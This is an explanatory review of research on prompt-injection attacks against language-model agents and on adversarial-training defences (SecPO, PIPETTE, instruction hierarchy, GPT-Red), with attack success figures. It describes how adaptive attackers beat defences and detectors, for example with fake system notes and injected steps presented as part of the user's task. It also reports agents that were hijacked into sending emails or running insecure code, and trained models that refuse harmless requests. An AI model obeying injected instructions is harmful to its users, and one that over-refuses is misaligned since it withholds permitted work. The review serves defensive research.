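### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), the source of the MELON figures given earlier, tested StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and ten other defences. Its 14 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks rather than injections.

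All the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker produces one or more candidate texts.
2. **Score.** The attacker runs them against the defended system and rates how close each came to the goal.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. **Update.** The attacker revises its candidates, or its way of producing them, and starts again.

The attacker that extracted secrets from three chatbots in the study by Deep and colleagues worked in much the same way. The method is general, and the attacker uses the feedback to adapt it to a particular defence.

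Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and people. They found gradient-based attacks such as GCG unreliable on text and used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes candidates in sessions of five rounds, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its weights unchanged, writes eight variations at a time on earlier attempts. Another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the software keeps a varied pool of the best. The search uses up to 800 queries per scenario.

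The reinforcement-learning attacker had the method section of each defence's paper. It could place text before the data in StruQ's test tasks, and it made the model print the chosen word in every case tested. At first, an attack could score well by repeating the chosen word many times, because repetition makes any language model more likely to print a word. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

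Most of this attacker's attempts against the trained defences imitated system instructions. StruQ's program removes forged delimiters, and Chen and colleagues had shown that near copies of the delimiters also failed. But an attacker can write text that reads like a system prompt without using a delimiter. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker largely from style. Training on a separate channel had apparently not made StruQ's model rely on the channel alone.

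For Meta-SecAlign, Nasr and colleagues used the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The paper on the defence had reported a success rate of about 2% for AgentDojo's static attacks, and they measured 5% on their selection. The search attack succeeded in 96%. They ran the same comparison on three models without this training:

| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
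|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The median covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the training. It cut the success rate of static attacks to a seventh and made the search attack take about two and a half times as long. That would stop someone who copies an attack from the internet and tries it once. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the training gives essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker, which is fair for an attacker who can make 40 attempts.

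AgentDojo's static attack is a single template with a different goal filled in each time. It ranked the four models in roughly the right order but greatly exaggerated the differences between them. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in three-quarters of the scenarios, though the model would have looked perfectly secure on the static attack alone.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be beaten at all. For Meta-SecAlign, this assumption hardly matters, because 37 queries take little computing power. The attacker's information matters more. Like the participants in Gray Swan's competition, the attacker was given the user's task and the model's output after every attempt. An outsider without those advantages could still download the model, guess at typical tasks and practise in private, much as Khan tested his attack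 on a copy of Cline's repository. A guessed task will not match the real one exactly, so 96% is probably higher than a real attacker would achieve on the first live attempt.

### Prompts and detectors

Defences that leave the model unchanged did no better. In the StruQ experiments, a sentence warning the model not to follow instructions in the data reduced the success of the strongest hand-written attack only from 96% to 83%, and repeating the original task after the data reduced it to 39%. Nasr and colleagues tested that repetition along with Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these prompting defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The exception was GPT-5 Mini, where its success rates were 69% and 47%. They also tested four detectors with Gemini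 2.5 Pro as the agent. The search attack got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor in at least 90% of scenarios, and past PIGuard in 71%, but PIGuard also cut Gemini's utility from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

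MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since these must then come from the injected text rather than the user. When the attacker did not know this, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3. When the attacker had the details of the defence, it wrote injections that applied only to the user's real request, and the rate rose to 95%.

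### People against automated search

Alongside the automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks scored more points, which encouraged participants to keep revising attacks that already worked.

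The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, which would probably have done better with several fresh starts. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

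People reportedly succeeded in every scenario, but on several tasks fewer than 3% of the submissions against GPT-5 models succeeded. In one travel task, the published success rate for GPT-5 is 0.0%, both with and without a detector. That fits the claim of success in every scenario only if successes were so rare that the rate rounded to zero, or if the published rates follow the competition's stricter rule, under which the agent also had to complete the user's own task.

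The competition results offer little evidence that the defences helped. Attacks succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it on four of six model configurations, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting may not have caused the increase, since different people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people with more practice. But if it had protected the models well, success rates should have clearly fallen.

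### Why the static scores were so low

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both passed tests that resembled their training. Chen and colleagues kept the test examples separate from the training examples and used different fake delimiters in each. But the hand-written attacks in both sets used the same few techniques, such as adding an instruction or faking a finished answer. A model that has learned to ignore those techniques will do well on new examples of them, but an adaptive attacker can try others.

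Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers that learned to resist only a weak attack. They add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. All three training-based defences came from published research, and the two against injection used open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, were also vulnerable, but outsiders can't measure how much the companies' own training had helped because they have no untrained versions for comparison. The attack success rate was 75% against GPT-5 Mini, well below the 96% against Meta-SecAlign, though the researchers expect the GPT-5 Mini figure to rise with a larger budget.

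Nasr and colleagues write that training has produced meaningful robustness only when attacks are optimised inside the training loop, as the min–max formula describes, and only against the kinds of attack used in that optimisation. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, since none of the three training defences they tested against language-model attacks optimised attacks inside the loop.

One of the twelve defences, Data Sentinel, did use a min–max objective, but to train a detector rather than the agent's own model. The detector is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If it fails to repeat the key, the application treats the text as an injection. Its developers trained it against attacks optimised to fool it and reported that it missed almost none. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case by redefining the terms of the task, so that the model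 did the attacker's task while appearing to do its own. Min–max training protects a model only against attacks that its inner search can find, and Data Sentinel's search had apparently never produced anything similar.

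## Training against an attacker that adapts

None of the training defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated searched for new attacks during training. ARLAS, an earlier published attempt to stop prompt injection with such a search, gained only about 1% even against AgentDojo's static attacks. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published SecPO, which combines this kind of search with a new loss function. An attacker with 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task hijacked their best model in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the same base model trained with Meta-SecAlign. This appears to be the best published result for an open-weight model against an attacker allowed that many attempts.

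### The search inside the training loop

A SecPO training example starts out like one for Meta-SecAlign, with a user's task, some data, and an instruction from another example to serve as the injection. SecPO then uses an existing method called PAIR to search for the most effective wording of that injection. The search begins with eight versions that use familiar tricks, such as claims of authority, corrections to the task and appeals to urgency. The model under training answers all eight. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it followed the injected instruction and suggests improvements to the injection. An attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, uses this feedback to write eight new versions.

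After 30 rounds, the software keeps the best of the 240 injections, places it in the data, and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to answer the user's task. The next batch of examples goes to the adjusted model, so the attacker has to find injections that work despite the latest training.

Successful injections can be quite subtle. In one, the user asks for a program that lists prime numbers. The injected text repeats this request and adds a fake system note that presents the attacker's task, making an anagram, as a required check on the finished code. A template filled with a randomly chosen instruction would rarely connect the two tasks this way.

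For Llama-3.1-8B, the 19,157 training examples required about 4.6 million trial answers. Chen and colleagues saved time by sending all the queries for each batch at once. The run took 18 hours on 16 processors, and they also paid for the two Gemini models.

This is a rough substitute for the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula, since it finds only the worst injection that one attacker model could produce in 240 tries. Chen and colleagues also tried a search that needed less compute and was closer to the image method. It adjusted the numbers that represent ten extra tokens instead of writing text. All six versions left Llama slightly more vulnerable to static attacks than Meta-SecAlign's templates did, and one cut Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% for Meta-SecAlign.

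### The term that changes in the loss

Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss in effect penalises the trained model for moving away from the original model's response to the injected input. The original model obeys injections, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

Chen and colleagues asked what an ideal reference model would do. It would answer an injected input as if the injection were absent, and it would answer a clean input exactly as the original does. Nobody has such a model. But the two requirements together determine its answers on every training example: they are the original model's answers to the clean input, which the researchers have, because they added the injection themselves. In the notation of the omelette example, with c for the clean input, the SecPO loss is

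loss = −log σ( β log [π(W | x) / π₀(W | c)] − β log [π(U | x) / π₀(U | c)] ).

The only change is that π₀ now reads c, where it used to read x. The model under training still reads the injected input.

Suppose that removing the yoga question makes the original model 100 times more likely to write the omelette recipe and a million times less likely to write the essay on yoga. Suppose also that training has reached the same point as before, with the recipe 20 times as probable as at the start and the essay a thousand times less probable. The old loss has fallen to 0.32. But the recipe is still only a fifth as probable as it was for the original model given the clean input, and the essay is a thousand times more probable. The expression in the outer brackets is 0.1 × (−1.6 − 6.9), or about −0.85, which gives a new loss of 1.2. At this point, the new loss adjusts the parameters about 2.6 times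 as strongly for this example as the old one does.

For any single example, the two losses push the parameters in the same direction and differ only in strength. The new loss gives more weight to examples in which the injection changed the original model's preference, so using it is not the same as training faster. In runs on Llama without attack search, the average log-probability of the unwanted answers fell to about −400 with the old loss and −700 with the new one.

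Chen and colleagues also prove that the loss approximates the ideal reference, assuming that the pairs of answers follow a particular statistical model of preferences. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this for their fixed pairs, so the experiments are better evidence for the new loss than the proof is.

### Results against new attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using three adaptive attacks on 1,024 examples from SEP, a set of instruction-following tasks with injected instructions. Two of the attacks, the genetic search from Nasr and colleagues' study and TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, made up to 800 attempts each per example. The third, PISmith, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. The researchers trained a separate PISmith attacker against each model and gave it ten attempts per example. An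 attack counted as successful only if a telltale word appeared in the answer and three judge models, voting three times each, all agreed that the model had obeyed the injected instruction.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
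| Searched attacks, old loss | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Searched attacks, new loss | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

TAP's success rates fell similarly. Stronger training attacks accounted for most of the improvement on Llama, while the new loss contributed more for Qwen under genetic search. When the attacker had access to Llama's internals, GCG's success rate fell from 8.7% with the old loss to 5.8% with the new one, but the rate for an attack using imitation delimiters rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.6%.

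The 8.8% comes from AgentDojo, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the genetic search on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It succeeded in 65 cases against the original Qwen, 63 after Meta-SecAlign and seven after SecPO. In all these tests, the application repeated the user's request after each tool result, which gave even the "undefended" Qwen some protection. Seven in 80 is compatible with a true rate between 3.6% and 17.2%, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. The 80 cases cover messaging, travel and office work, but not banking. None of the training examples involved tools, so the model's resistance carried over from simple text tasks to agents. GPT-5.5, which Chen and colleagues tested in the same way, failed in nine cases, but the difference between nine and seven is too small to show which model is more resistant.

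SecPO also helped against difficult static attacks. Over 1,838 cases on DTaP, a test bed for agents in areas such as medicine, finance and customer service, Meta-SecAlign lowered the success rate from 50.8% to 45.9%, while SecPO lowered it to 7.6%. In another test, the attacker wrote instructions onto images and refined them over 1,600 attempts. These attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the original Qwen and the Meta-SecAlign version, but never against the SecPO version, even though its training contained no images.

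The models stayed about as useful as they were before training. Llama's average over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following went from 46.9% to 47.5%, and Qwen's from 88.9% to 89.1%. Qwen completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, up from 89.7%, and 43 of 60 tasks on AgentDyn, the same as before. AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its plan because of what it reads, for example by replacing a pair of shoes if their rating is low. The two agent tests contain only 97 and 60 tasks, so a loss of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

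The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo also rose, from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 against SecPO, and the average number of queries rose from 109 to 227. The SecPO averages come from only seven attacks and exclude spending on tasks where every attempt failed. If queries cost the same on those tasks, an attacker who tried all 80 tasks would have paid about $18 per success against Meta-SecAlign and about $1,300 against SecPO. These figures depend heavily on the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues have released a version of the search that uses cheaper models, and running it on all 80 tasks costs less than $200 even if every attempt fails.

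The test attacks were new to the models but somewhat similar to attacks they had trained against. In genetic search, TAP and PAIR, a language model rewrites injections in response to a judge's scores, so training against one should help with the others. Chen and colleagues do not report any tests with human attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' study, hundreds of people together outperformed the automated search, so skilled human attackers would probably succeed more than 8.8% of the time.

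### Live attacks and saved ones

Chen and colleagues ran the search only against Llama-3.1-8B. They saved the winning injections and used them to train Qwen, the model with the 8.8% result, so Qwen was not trained against a live attacker. Its training took seven hours on eight processors. They call this method offline adversarial training. Strictly speaking, it is training on a fixed set of attacks, as with Meta-SecAlign, but the attacks are much stronger.

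With the old loss, genetic search succeeded 29.2% of the time against the Llama trained on live attacks and 60.9% of the time against the Qwen trained on saved attacks. With the new loss, the rates were 12.3% and 13.3%. The gap under the old loss suggests that training on saved attacks produces a weaker defense, but the two models also differ in size and design. Chen and colleagues report no run that trained Qwen on live attacks, so it is unclear how much reusing attacks weakens the defense.

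In a more controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen twice with SecOPD, a related method for models that reason before they answer, and changed only the injections. Replacing the original simulated injections with the saved ones cut the success rate of genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%, and the attack success rate on DTaP from 48.4% to 15.5%. The quality of the training attacks therefore matters even when the attacks don't adapt during training, though genetic search still succeeded on about a third of the SEP examples.

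Many of the saved injections probably failed against Llama itself. The run involved about 75 updates to the model, and after the first 30 or so the search rarely found anything effective, but the software saved the best candidate anyway. These weaker injections may still be useful for training a model that hasn't yet learned to resist them, but a set made for Llama would include attacks on weaknesses peculiar to Qwen only by chance. The set is also public, so an attacker can study the injections the model was trained on.

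### What still gets through

Chen and colleagues read through the seven successful attacks on AgentDojo and 140 on DTaP. In many, the attacker presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one DTaP case, a user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. According to the project's README, the tests would pass only if the agent also created a helper file with an outdated, insecure hashing function and then ran it. The agent repaired the environment and also created and ran the file. The attacker in the Cline case used the same tactic in the issue title.

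In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not notice these attacks.

Injections succeed more often when they are close to the user's task, but they do not always succeed. On DTaP, Chen and colleagues identified 481 cases in which the injection was meant to change something central to the task, such as by asking for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wanted a patient diagnosed. SecPO failed in 12.3% of these cases, about twice its failure rate on the rest, and Meta-SecAlign failed in 55.1%.

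Some attacks might not need an instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a false bug report could lead an agent to decide on its own to download the attacker's package. SecPO trains a model to ignore instructions in data, so it offers no obvious protection against data that is false but contains no instructions.

### Trust labels, reasoning and outside tests

SecPO depends on the application to label text correctly, with trusted instructions under the user role and everything untrusted under a separate "input" role. The researchers applied these labels themselves in their tests. They exclude cases where an agent must work out from context whom to trust, and cases where it should follow an instruction in a file because the instruction fits the user's request. They describe handling the second kind reliably as an open problem. An assistant whose owner often asks it to handle the requests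 in an email would regularly face this problem.

The main experiments also had reasoning switched off, although many agents now reason before they act. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied a similar idea to five reasoning models, again using the original model's response to the clean input as the target. One version trained the model to reproduce that response, including the reasoning. The other trained the model to match the original model's hidden states, rather than its answer, at the last few tokens before reasoning starts.

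An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models. On gpt-oss-20b, its success rate fell to 57.4% with the first version of the defense and 37.0% with the second, but neither version withstood the attacker on a small Gemma model. Shah and colleagues trained on only 500 injections from fixed formats, so these results do not show how well training on SecPO's stronger attacks would protect a reasoning model. The SecOPD experiment is more relevant, because Qwen reasoned during its DTaP test and still benefited from the saved attacks.

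SecPO's developers ran all the attacks on it described here, using their own reconstruction of Nasr and colleagues' search. One of that study's authors confirmed that the reconstruction was faithful. The developers have released the trained models. A separate group, He, Wang and colleagues (*PIPETTE*, 2026), tested the related SecOPD model with a genetic search that used a small 4-billion-parameter attacker and made up to 248 attempts per task. The search succeeded in 12 of 40 AgentDojo tasks against SecOPD, compared with 28 against the undefended Qwen.

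### Why more attacks can train a weaker model

The main subject of the PIPETTE study is which attacks are worth training on. A developer who wants thousands of them can train a language model to write them. PISmith works this way, and so does RL-Hammer, a similar attacker. For each task, the attacker writes a group of injections and tries them on the target. An injection receives a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Training then calculates

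A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and makes the injections with a positive A more probable. If two of eight injections work, each success gets an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. An attacker earns no more for a new trick than for one it has used a thousand times. Once a trick works in all eight attempts, every reward equals the mean, and the rewards no longer push the attacker to try anything else.

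To address this problem, both attackers' training includes rewards for variety, but those rewards concern wording. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable text, and the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to work. RL-Hammer can get a bonus for injections that differ from one another, but its developers found that it earned the bonus by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text in front of the same trick.

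He and colleagues ran both attackers against undefended models in 560 practice tasks and collected every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained the models on each collection in two ways. One trained the model to imitate its own behaviour on clean inputs. The other used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

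The researchers tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training: genetic search, TAP, and a static attack that imitates the markers that separate roles. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three worked. PIPETTE, in the last column, is the researchers' own attacker.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
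|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is substantial, and 40 tasks are too few to rule out chance. The 95% intervals are roughly 32% to 64% for 19 losses and 15% to 44% for 11. If the two collections were equally good and each model were tested on a separate sample of tasks, a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten.

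Both models faced the same 40 tasks, however, so the strength of the evidence depends on which tasks each model lost. The difference is very unlikely to be chance if all 11 losses were among the 19, but the evidence is weak if the two lists overlapped little, and the totals don't show the overlap. The other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks, which is almost no evidence of a real difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection of attacks trains a safer model, but only weak evidence that it trains a weaker one.

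The rates are not representative of typical tasks either. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

On PISmith's attacks, imitation also reduced the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 16.5%. An agent that completes so few of its user's tasks will presumably complete fewer of an attacker's too, which may partly explain imitation's low figures.

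### Rewarding new tricks

He and colleagues think the attackers' collections contained many versions of a few tricks. To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They converted the descriptions into vectors and searched for a small set of building blocks whose combinations could reproduce them. One block is the claim that the user's task is already finished. Another disguises the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. A grader model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the blocks found so far explained a set of unseen attacks.

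If an attacker kept discovering new tricks, that score should have risen throughout its training. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B it levelled off at about 0.2, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell after the first stages. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.6. It receives the usual reward for success plus a second one,

r = s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack works and E is the grader's score for how well the known blocks explain it. Repeating an old trick in new words therefore earns almost nothing extra. The software regularly rebuilds the set of blocks while keeping the old ones, so the attacker can't profit from the same discovery twice or return to an earlier one.

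Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers would need to compare collections of equal size to do so. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that narrow coverage alone caused the weaker results, and they have not checked the grader against human judgement.

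The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the defending model learns. Before each action, the model must reason about whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's request. The model also receives feedback on each token it writes. The software compares the token's probability given a note to ignore the injection with its probability given a note to obey it. Tokens that are more likely with the first note receive a higher reward. This feedback can distinguish an agent that stops early from one that obeys the attacker, whereas a single reward for the whole task treats them the same.

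With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of legitimate tasks, compared with 61.9% before training. On larger models, training reduced the number of tasks in which genetic search succeeded, out of 40, from 37 to four against gpt-oss-20b and from 28 to two against Qwen3.6-27B. These figures aren't directly comparable with SecPO's 8.8%, because the attacker was much weaker and had less than a third as many attempts.

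The same four researchers had reported the problem in June, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They added RL-Hammer's injections to a set of static training attacks and found that most of the injections followed two of AgentDojo's stock templates. After training on the combined set, Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Training on this narrow set still helped overall. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of genetic search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

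The June paper tests the same two remedies, and its evidence for reasoning is stronger than its evidence for variety. When He and colleagues trained the model to check its actions against the user's task, the average success rate of unseen static attacks fell further, from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of genetic search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. To test the reward for variety, they divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each. With the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last, while without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The final rates differ by only five percentage points.

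SecPO may avoid some of this repetition because it starts a new search for every example, whereas PISmith and RL-Hammer each train one attacker whose learned patterns carry over from task to task. Chen and colleagues did not measure how varied SecPO's attacks were, so this advantage is only plausible.

PIPETTE's attacker works only on the undefended model and stops before the defender's training begins, so it never adapts to the defense. He et al. write that a single pass like this cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. They also suspect that a second round would be difficult to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from.

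## Adversarial training at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

SecPO's developers could measure the effect of their training by comparing the same model with and without it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also train their models to resist injections, but most of their published results compare successive products. Successive models differ in size, training data and often safeguards, so a newer model's lower attack success rate could have several causes. OpenAI has published the most useful evidence, including an experiment in which people attacked a small model before and after the training.

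### Ranking the sources of instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced OpenAI's ranking of roles in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024). They argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from strangers, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results.

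A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would also ignore reasonable ones, such as a customer asking a car dealer's chatbot to answer in Spanish. The researchers therefore wrote two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank. The model had to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it generally had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Chen and colleagues later designed SecPO's loss around the same goal.

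OpenAI already used a trained attacker for injections in web pages. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text for search results that confused the original model, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give its normal answer despite that text. The attacker was trained against the original model, so its attacks did not adapt as GPT-3.5 Turbo's training progressed.

Resistance to requests for the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate, so their approach doesn't cover cases where a user asks an assistant to follow the instructions in an email.

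### One model before and after training

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on a new set of hierarchy tasks and compared the resulting model, GPT-5-Mini-R, with the original. By then OpenAI reserved the system role for its own messages and gave application developers a separate role below it, so the order of priority was system, developer, user, tool.

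Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a progressive narrowing of the responses a model may give. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that the instructions of the i-th role allow, starting from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions and should do so. If the user asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both, so it should disregard the user's request.

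Read literally, this rule would permit many indirect injections. For example, a user who asks for a flight number has not forbidden the assistant to forward the sales figures. An email requesting those figures therefore conflicts with no other instruction, and a model following the rule could obey it. The 2024 paper avoided this gap by counting unrelated instructions as conflicts.

The training tasks are deliberately simple. A high-ranking message sets a rule, such as never using a certain word, and a short program checks whether the response follows it. The attacker, a language model with fixed weights and no safety guardrails, writes a lower-ranked message. It tries each draft on the current version of the model being trained and uses the result of the check to revise the draft, until its budget runs out. Training then rewards the model being trained for responses that follow the rule.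 Because the attacker always works against the latest version, this is adversarial training in the strict sense.

A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever it saw a password. To prevent this, the researchers added tasks in which a suspicious-looking request is allowed and refusing it counts as a failure. Leaving those tasks out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who published only the robustness scores could make the less helpful model look better.

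OpenAI then paid 127 remote workers to attack the models. The workers revised their attempts as they went, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. In one version, a second copy of the trained model checked each response for violations.

| | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R | GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 271 | 265 | 268 |
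| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 | 43 |
| Tasks on which an attack succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The drop from 36.2% to 11.7% is far too large to be chance, and the workers made more attempts on the trained model. The monitor's further reduction is less certain, because it could be chance with two samples of about 265. There were only 19 types of task, so each "task" in the table is presumably one worker's attack on one type. Most combinations had 17 workers. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 17 would succeed about 88% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some types must be harder than others, but 11.7% is only the success rate for a single attacker.

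These workers acted as users and attacked the same kinds of task that the model had trained on. The evidence on injections in tool results comes from fixed attacks. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on an internal OpenAI benchmark, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a published test.

The training made the model slightly worse at chat. In a comparison of chat answers, its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed.

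This is the clearest evidence that a leading developer's training works, because it compares the same model before and after training. However, it measures only the combined effect of the whole training package. Guo and colleagues varied the mix of tasks but not the attacker, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from attacks that adapted during training. They also froze GPT-5-Mini-R and trained an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training.

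### A trained attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to hijack its browser agent. While reasoning about an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which returned the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would have produced in response. The model then revised the draft. OpenAI does not show users its agents' full reasoning, so its own attacker had information that an outsider would lack.

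In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks steered the agent through workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The same update strengthened the safeguards around the model. The post shows that OpenAI's attacker found serious flaws, but it gives no attack success rates for either change, so readers can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

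### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, the attacker used in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, came from scaling up this approach. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a form of self-play in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time.

Each round starts with a task OpenAI uses to train its models' ordinary abilities, such as searching the web or repairing code. Software chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It writes a draft to a file and runs the defender on the draft. Depending on the task, the attacker may then see everything the defender did and how probable each token of the response was. It edits the draft and tries again.

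Once the attacker submits a final version, the software discards the trial runs and checks that the attack follows the rules. An attack that breaks them earns no reward. Otherwise, the software adds the attack to the defender's input, and the defender continues its task from there. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task, so the defender should gain little by refusing to act. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

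OpenAI had to train the attacker against many defenders to keep its attacks varied, because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a few tricks, as PISmith and RL-Hammer did. The different weaknesses of these defenders encourage variety, which PIPETTE encourages by rewarding novelty. In one early run against nine defenders with fixed weights, some attacks that worked on one defender failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to the target.

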